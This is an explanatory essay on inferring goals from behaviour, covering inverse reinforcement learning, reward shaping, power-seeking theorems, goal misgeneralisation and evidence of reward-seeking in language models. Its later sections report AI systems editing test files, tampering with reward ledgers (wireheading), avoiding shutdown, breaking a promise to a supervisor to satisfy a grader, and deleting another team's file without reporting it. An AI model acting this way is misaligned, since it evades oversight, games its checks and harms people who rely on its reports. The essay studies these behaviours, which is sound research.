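An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to infer the reward function from it. Suppose an inspector watches the factory for a year without seeing its accounts. The inspector knows how machines wear out, sees the owner repair every worn machine immediately, and wants to know what the owner is trying to achieve.

### The inverse problem

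In 1964 Kalman posed this as a problem in control theory: given a rule for acting, find all the costs for which the rule is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. In the ship problem with a cost of $x^2 + \rho u^2$ per step, a captain who always corrects a fraction $L$ of the deviation is optimal for exactly one weight:

$$\rho = \frac{1-L}{L^2}$$

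Only a negative weight would explain a captain who corrects 150% of the deviation, so an observer could conclude that this captain is not minimising any cost of this form.

This neat answer depends on the restricted form of the cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also include a product of the state and the action, every linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the captain who overcorrects, $(u + 1.5x)^2$ is such a cost because it is zero whenever the captain follows the rule. But this cost merely restates the rule, so it doesn't explain why the captain follows it.

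Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to copy skilled behaviour and to discover what reward a natural system is optimising. If rewards depend only on the state, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) writes the condition that they must satisfy as

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

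Here $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} r$ is the value function of the observed policy, as in policy iteration. The condition is that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the observed action does.

For the machine, let a good machine earn $g$ per week and a worn one $w$, and let a repair cost $c$ on top of the week's lost earnings. With γ = 0.9, repairing is optimal if one repair is at least as good as none, which works out to

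$$0.9\,g - 0.55\,c \ge 1.45\,w$$

A year of watching repairs establishes only this inequality. If the inspector knows that $g$ is 4 and $w$ is 2, then a repair costs at most 1.27. It could also be free, as in the original problem, or $c$ could be −100 because the owner enjoys repairs. If the inspector knows none of the three numbers, at least half of all possible reward functions remain, because reversing the signs of one that fails the inequality always gives one that satisfies it. Setting all three to zero also works. As *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

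Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed policy, one that makes it beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If the inspector does this for the machine, with one reward per state between −4 and 4, the result is 4 for a good machine and −4 for a worn one. These rewards predict the repairs correctly, but they wrongly imply that the owner wants a good machine for its own sake rather than for the money.

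### Adding rewards that change nothing

Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, but this practice, called *reward shaping*, can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point.

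Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add to each step's reward the quantity

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. To see what this does to an agent's total, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path that starts at $s_0$:

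$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. The term left over at the end shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of policies and the gap between any two of them stay the same.

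Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added reward for transitions changes the best policy in some decision process, so nobody can rely on it without knowing more about the process. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still harmless.)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a loop can earn shaping reward. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, every step earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1, and an agent that goes round in circles collects it forever. Circling gives it no advantage, because every other policy collects the same discounted total of 10. In a maze that ends at an exit, the potential of the exit must be zero. The last step then earns an extra 10, which makes up for the shaping rewards the agent would have collected by staying.

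### The same behaviour with a different horizon

The optimal value function can serve as a potential. For the machine, $V^*$ is 27.59 when it is good and 24.83 when it is worn. With this potential, the shaped reward for running a worn machine is 2 + 0.9 × 24.83 − 24.83 = −0.48.

| Action | Original reward | Average reward with $\Phi = V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 4 | 0 |
| Run a worn machine | 2 | −0.48 |
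| Repair a worn machine | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward for each action equals its advantage under the optimal policy. An owner with these rewards repairs every worn machine even with γ = 0, when only the current week counts, because repairing has a reward of 0 and running the machine has a reward of −0.48. This short-sighted owner, who dislikes running worn machines, acts the same in every state as the far-sighted owner who wants money.

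The inspector therefore can't infer the horizon from the behaviour without knowing the rewards, or the rewards without knowing the horizon. For a general discount factor, the repairs establish only that

$$\gamma\, g - \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)c \ge \Big(1 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)w$$

With the original rewards, this gives γ ≥ 2/3, the threshold from the third section. With γ = 0, it means that the owner likes repairing at least as much as running a worn machine. In any finite decision process, an observer can likewise pick any discount factor below 1 and find rewards that make the observed actions optimal. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that once the transition probabilities, the policy and such a discount factor are fixed, each table of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. The observer can therefore write down action values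 that favour the observed actions and calculate the rewards from them.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its goal either. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. For a broad class of action-selection rules, an observer could not tell the two apart from their behaviour at any stage of learning, so what looks like an additional goal may be only a difference in initial estimates.

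### What mistakes and comparisons add

Observers sometimes have better evidence about the reward than an optimal policy provides. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited amount of each kind of data. If any of these differ from the true one, the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

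An owner who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally. Suppose the owner chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, so that worse mistakes are rarer. Since repairing is better by 0.48, the owner repairs a worn machine 62% of the time. An inspector who knows this rule can work back from 62% to 0.48. If the inspector also knows that $g$ is 4 and $w$ is 2, they can infer that the repair cost is exactly zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that such noisy behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and one other change, which shifts reward between the possible results of an action without altering the action's average reward.

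People's comparisons can reveal still more. If the probability that someone prefers one short sequence of steps to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward, comparisons of all possible sequences determine the reward of every possible step. For example, if a person picks a week that earns 4 over a week that earns 2 about 88% of the time, we can infer that the difference is 2. Someone who always picks the better week reveals only the order, which is not enough to decide between a certain 2 and a gamble on 4. The size of the difference is inferred from how often the person picks the worse week, so the inference depends on having the right model of this noise. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in the assumed way, and that real data sets are finite.

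For many purposes the remaining ambiguity is harmless. An apprentice who only wants to run the same machines as well as the owner can use any reward that fits, provided it singles out the owner's actions as best, which the zero reward does not. But a reward that fits may mislead the apprentice on a different machine. A reward of 4 for running a good machine fits the same data as a reward of 8 if it stays good and 0 if it wears out, because each outcome happens half the time. If the new machine always wears out after one week, the first reward gives earnings of 4 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, data with this ambiguity place no limit on the average reward of an action whose transition probabilities have changed.

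*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a similar point about shaping. Suppose the apprentice has learned the right-hand column of the table above. Using those numbers, it would still choose to repair the new machine, although leaving it worn is worth 20 and always repairing it is worth only 18.95. The error arises because the numbers are averages over the next state, calculated with the old machine's rate of wear. The full formula, which keeps the term for the next state, would have given the right answer because the shaping theorem holds for any transition probabilities.

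The inspector can use the same sensitivity to learn more. An owner who wants only money leaves the new machine worn, since one repair would be worth 19.8. If the inspector sees this and the repairs to the old machine, and knows that $g$ is 4 and $w$ is 2, he can infer that a repair costs between −0.2 and 1.27. That rules out an owner who repairs machines for pleasure. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments, because different kinds of data from a single environment tend to leave similar ambiguities.

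### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, whereas a reward for being in a valuable state is never subtracted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how much harm the missing subtraction can do.

In the *common* state the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the *terminal goal*, which pays a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is always to move on, and it earns

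$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.01 and $M$ = 100, this is about 0.97. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1.

Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Staying there earns 5 per step, while going round averages only about 1.03 because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. An agent that is optimal under the designer's rewards therefore follows the worst policy under the true rewards. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal has this effect, and 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

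It is tempting to reward the instrumental goal because it is valuable. Under the average-reward criterion, a state's value is the expected total by which later rewards exceed the long-run average. Setting the common state's value to 0 gives the following values.

| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

Marklund and colleagues define the *degree of conflation* β as the weight on $V^*$ in a reward that mixes the two columns, $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$. In this example, a β of just over 2% is enough to make staying at the instrumental goal optimal. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough. Shaping with the same values would not cause this, because an agent that stays put gains no potential.

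The next theorem concerns rewards learned from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program fits rewards by assuming that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leads. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for the sake of their health, despite disliking the taste. Suppose people compare single transitions from the same state and judge them by the rewards so far plus the value of the final state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so each choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The program fits this as a difference in reward, and with unlimited data it learns the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, using this value function as the reward produces the worst policy for every $M$ above about 1.01.

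Something like this happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its learned reward is high for short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, it could keep producing such periods forever without curing the patient, since a cured patient stops coming.

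Mixing value into the reward is not always harmful. In the machine problem, adding $V^*$ to every reward leaves repair optimal, because a good machine is both valuable and profitable to run. Marklund and colleagues name two features that make an environment vulnerable: high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states with low rewards that it can visit often. They proved their theorem about small mixtures only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They leave open how often the problem occurs in practice.

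One possible remedy is to fit a better model of how people choose. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that learns a reward function and a value function together, and scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. Under this model, the scores of two clips that end in the same state differ only because of their rewards, so comparing the clips helps to separate ends from means. Another possibility is to learn advantages, like the −0.48 in the machine problem. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues, who noted that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but found that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

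### Keeping options open

Some actions are useful for so many goals that seeing an agent take one reveals little about its goal. Suppose an agent can take action A, which leads to a state it can never leave, or action B, which leads to a junction where it can choose among three other such states. To maximise its long-run reward, the agent must end up in whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards at random from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so action B is optimal with probability 3/4.

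If action A leads to one final state and action B leads to a choice of three others, an observer who sees an optimal agent take A knows which state it likes best, but one who sees it take B can rule out only one of the four. When the state behind A is "switched off" and the other three are different things to do while running, an agent that avoids being switched off has given almost no evidence about its goal.

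Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general theorems of this kind. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

The definition of power subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer influence it, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the state behind A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

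The result depends on how the rewards are drawn. If the distribution always puts the only reward on the state behind A, then A is always optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore rely on a symmetry of the environment. If any four different numbers are assigned to the four final states in all 24 possible orders, the largest is behind B in 18 of them. Similarly, whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. Many environments in which an agent can be switched off or destroyed have this structure. Turner and colleagues prove that, in these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available and, for an agent that maximises average reward, to head for larger sets of possible final states.

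The theorems assume a finite decision process whose state the agent can see, a reward that depends on the state, and an exactly optimal policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. The tendency can disappear if the agent is short-sighted. With γ = 0, only the reward of the next state matters, and A and B are equally likely to be best.

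One reason to be careful about applying these theorems to real systems is that the count depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the agent behind A could choose among five ways of being switched off that differ only in the message left in a log file, there would be five final states behind A and three behind B. Most reward functions would then favour being switched off. The theorem doesn't specify which differences between outcomes to count, so someone has to decide.

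Designers also don't choose rewards at random. "Most reward functions" means most of the mathematically possible ones, few of which anyone would ever write down, and a designer can deliberately choose one that rewards being switched off. The theorem does counter the objection that only a human-like desire for power would make a machine avoid being switched off, since it assumes nothing human about the agent. But it does not give the probability that a particular system will behave this way, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension from optimal to learned policies for future work.

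Marklund and colleagues describe another case in which an agent avoids being switched off, even though its designer wants it to shut down. If the learned reward gives some credit for steps toward shutdown, the agent may earn the most reward by taking such steps forever and never shutting down.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

All of these results assume that the agent is optimising something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far this is true of a given system. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

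Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a given utility function, consider the policies $\pi_\beta$ that favour better actions more or less strongly, depending on β, and are otherwise as random as possible. In a decision process these are the policies that the soft Bellman equation produces with a uniformly random reference policy. The score of an observed policy π is how much better the best of them predicts its actions than random guessing does:

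$$\text{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

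The goal-directedness score for a goal falls when that goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff and enlarged the goal region from one square to several. The score for the intended goal fell because many policies would now do well by chance. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because each policy led to the nearest goal squares and so looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal.

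A high goal-directedness score does not distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the decision is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the target. This week's repair affects later earnings only through the machine's condition next week, so by this measure the owner seems to want a good machine at least as much as the money it will earn. The inspector reached the same conclusion using Ng and Russell's method.

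The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the observer allows a utility function that rewards those actions, as the earlier cost $(u+1.5x)^2$ does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. Computing it also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

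Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. They argue that if there is no cheese, every mouse is as goal-directed toward it as possible, because wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. This objection seems weak, because the measure gives all those mice a score of zero. Their argument about how much detail a goal's description should include is harder to answer. A tennis player trying to win a match and one trying to win it by a wide margin may play the same shots, and one can always add another condition to the goal. They also show that the calculation becomes much harder when several agents respond to one another.

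They conclude that a score describes how well somebody's model of a system fits it. MacDermott and colleagues say something similar. This doesn't make the score useless, because once an observer has chosen the variables, whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than chance is a matter of fact.

Behaviour also reflects ability, since a mouse that cannot smell will miss the cheese however much it wants to find it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that uses controlled tests to measure a system's abilities, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with them. Xu and Rivera instead trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using example networks trained with sparse or dense feedback. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such classifiers have the same difficulty telling a goal from a more detailed version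 of it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies both behaviour and internal representations, argues that success at a task becomes a weaker sign that a system has the intended goal as systems become more capable. A system with a different goal may also behave well when that serves its goal. If we observe a system only in situations where both goals favour the same behaviour, we cannot tell from its behaviour which goal it has.

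## Does a system trained on a reward come to pursue that reward?

Someone who trains a program knows its reward function, whereas the factory inspector had only behaviour to go on. But the program's goal may not be what that function rewards, as the example of the program that relied on a warning lamp shows. Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are, and about whether a very capable program would end up pursuing the task, the reward signal or neither.

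### The signal and what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that plans in an unknown environment and learns its goal from the rewards it receives. A large reward is evidence that something in the world satisfied the people who sent it, and the agent has to work out what. One hypothesis is that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this hypothesis.

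Suppose the program that runs the factory receives its reward from a ledger, in which a clerk enters each week's earnings. "The reward is what the factory earns" and "the reward is the number in the ledger" fit every week so far. The program can find out which is right by spending a week on altering the ledger so that it shows 10 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the sums are the same as for the program that could replace its reward function. The alteration is worth 90 if the ledger hypothesis is right and 24.83 if it is wrong, compared with 27.59 for running the factory well. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the ledger hypothesis, the experiment pays when

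$$62.41\,p > 2.76\,(1-p)$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 4.2%. The experiment will succeed, because the reward really does come from the ledger, and the program will then have no reason to care about the machine. This is often called *wireheading*.

The conclusion rests on assumptions, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the program must form the ledger hypothesis, give it more than a tiny probability, be able to alter the ledger, and value reward in later weeks. With γ = 0, it ignores later weeks and so gains nothing from the experiment. Such short-sightedness is one of five remedies they discuss, though they have concerns about all of them.

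*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from the same premise, that rewards are evidence about a hidden quantity the agent is trying to maximise, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares rewards to the light on the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is. The light updates the estimate, but what the brain is estimating is the distance, not the light. Similarly, an agent can disregard a reward it has manufactured once it knows the cause, as a person can disregard an optical illusion.

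The factory program would behave this way if it gave the ledger hypothesis zero probability from the start. The disagreement is therefore about the agent's prior, and the rewards can't settle it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learns its goal from a user, and it has the same problem.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Alexander Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems, doubts that a trained system will reason about its reward in this way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He expects deep reinforcement learning to produce mostly other kinds of agent.

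Turner bases his argument on what the updates do. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at those moments, so the update strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But it has never acted in order to be updated, so he sees no reason for it to start pressing the button.

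The policy-gradient formula fits this description because it leaves out the reward for any action the agent never takes. If the factory program starts with a one-in-a-million chance of altering the ledger each week, about 1% of 10,000-week training runs will include an alteration. In the other 99%, the program ends up exactly as it would have if altering the ledger had earned nothing.

Turner grants that an alteration early in training would make another more likely, and advises keeping the button away from the system until it can foresee what pressing it would do. He thinks a robot that cares about putting trash away will by then avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about trash. Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agent protects its utility function for the same reason.

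Q-learning is guaranteed to find the optimal policy for its reward function only if the agent tries everything. Turner argues that these convergence theorems don't show that real agents will come to pursue reward, because a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Training does select for systems that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for systems that seek something that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, seeking red objects works as well as seeking reward.

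The essay's claims are narrower than its title. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited it to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the environment, such as PPO. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems are approaching AIXI. He also expects capable systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. A broad mix of tasks might strengthen that interest, because tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have reward in common. He had not yet analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Both caveats apply to today's language models, which are pretrained and then trained on a broad mix of tasks.

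### What a program consults when it chooses

Critics of the essay replied that the answer depends on the algorithm. A program that plans by predicting its future rewards can reasonably be described as optimising reward. Many planners instead use a learned value function, as AlphaZero does at the end of its search unless the game is about to finish. Such a program optimises the learned estimate, which may be wrong about situations that never came up in training.

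The ledger separates the cases. Suppose that nobody altered it during training, and that the program now has the opportunity.

| Program | What it consults | When it alters the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a reward model | Predicted rewards in imagined futures | If its model has learned to predict the number in the ledger, and not the factory's earnings |
| Planner with a learned value function | Estimated value of imagined states | If the estimate happens to be high for a factory with an altered ledger |
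| Policy without planning | The action probabilities that training produced | If habits from other situations carry over to this one |

Cohen and colleagues write about the first program, and Turner has written about the third since his 2023 note, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They still disagree about which kind of program a capable system will be. Some of Turner's critics expect it to be a planner, because people plan their most important decisions. Whether a planner would pursue reward also depends on whether its learned evaluation tracks the reward signal or what usually causes that signal, and on whether a system that already has other goals would protect them from further training.

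The rows of the table also overlap in practice. Reasoning models belong in the last row because developers train them with policy gradients. But these models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can include a prediction of what the grader will accept, which is what a planner with a reward model computes.

### Several goals can fit the same training

Two reward functions that agree on every step that occurs during training produce the same updates, and therefore the same network, even if they differ elsewhere. In a new situation, the network may act in a way that scores well under only one of them, but the training rewards can't be the reason, because they were equally compatible with the other. (Similarly, an optimal policy remains optimal whatever actions it specifies for states it never reaches.) The goal the system appears to have then depends on what the network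 and the algorithm learn most easily.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but uses that competence to do the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

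To distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed if it went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% if it got stuck when it started from a new square. They admit that this calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

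Varied training helps a good deal. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test levels, although an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. For *CoinRun* (2023), researchers let an agent keep learning, without reward, in levels with moved coins, and reported that it generalised to the right goal. Both remedies require someone to anticipate the situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

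In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It came to treat the keys as worth having even though only the chests were rewarded, unlike in Marklund and colleagues' example, where a designer rewards the means by mistake.

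These results support Turner's claim that a system can be trained on a reward without coming to pursue it. They are only weak evidence against Cohen and colleagues' argument, which concerns agents that can form hypotheses about where their rewards come from. A small network that plays CoinRun from the screen has no obvious way to form such hypotheses and no access to the reward.

The third position has the most direct support, which comes from the agent's internals. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, so it had both a policy and a critic, which is a learned value function. Over 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with high value. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate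 was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stayed there, but in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, but its critic assigned high value to the wall, and its policy ran right. A planner that used this critic to evaluate imagined positions would have stopped at the wall, so the same training run could have produced two agents with different apparent goals. "Run right" doesn't fully describe the policy either, because the policy collected the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

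### Language models and their graders

A language model is trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it therefore has the idea of pursuing the grader's approval available from the start. A model that pursues approval is hard to detect, because it behaves like one that serves the developers whenever the grader is right.

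In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs to test whether it pursues reward. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each was told the grader prefers, the more *reward-seeking* the model is. Changing only the grader's preference would not be enough, because the model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

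They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at successive points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. Of two copies of the model, one had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

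| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty and the leadership did not, so its behaviour followed the grader rather than simply a determination to finish the task. In tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew over the run, while the balance among users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

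This is the best evidence so far for something like Cohen and colleagues' prediction, although following the grader's judgement is not the same as taking control of the reward. Turner's caveats about broad training and pretrained models apply to o3, even though his essay might seem to cover such policies. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. Their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

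Training a model to cheat makes it more responsive to the grader in general. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had rewarded two open models for passing software tests until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues used short programs to measure how far each model shifted toward the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the change.

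In a November 2025 study cited by Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training became more likely to misbehave in situations unlike those they had trained on. Telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, partly prevents this. The same cheat can earn the same reward with or without that instruction, but the resulting models generalise differently. This favours Turner's view that the reward function does not by itself determine what a system learns to pursue. It does not show what the misbehaving models were pursuing, if anything.

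Some evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could identify from internal activity whether an environment was easy to cheat in, and this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

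The last result shows that the model was using the representation, which a classifier alone can't establish. The model may have been planning for the grader's approval, or it might have represented the grader to work out what an unclear task required. Suppressing the representation would lower its reward in either case. Unlike the CoinRun critic's value estimates, neither finding shows how the model values one outcome against another.

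### Why a cheating rate does not identify a goal

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

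A difference that large is informative about how the models behave, but the score combines several kinds of behavior. Faisal explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent would be a reward-seeker only if it did this to get a good score. It may equally have been pursuing the literal task with no concern for the other team, or have failed to check whether anyone needed the file.

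Two models that cheat at the same rate can also have very different goals. Suppose one cheats whenever it believes nobody is checking, which happens in 10% of test runs, and another cheats through carelessness in a random 10%. If all checking stops and the first model notices, it will cheat in every run, while the second will still cheat in 10%. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a system that wants reward, one with a collection of habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that such systems may act very differently once in use, and that the behavioral selection model omits how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them.

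The rate of cheating also depends on the circumstances. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, playing chess and tic-tac-toe against a computer, cheated less when they had a workable alternative. Changing the alternatives can change the rate without changing the goal, though the pattern resembles a planner weighing costs against benefits.

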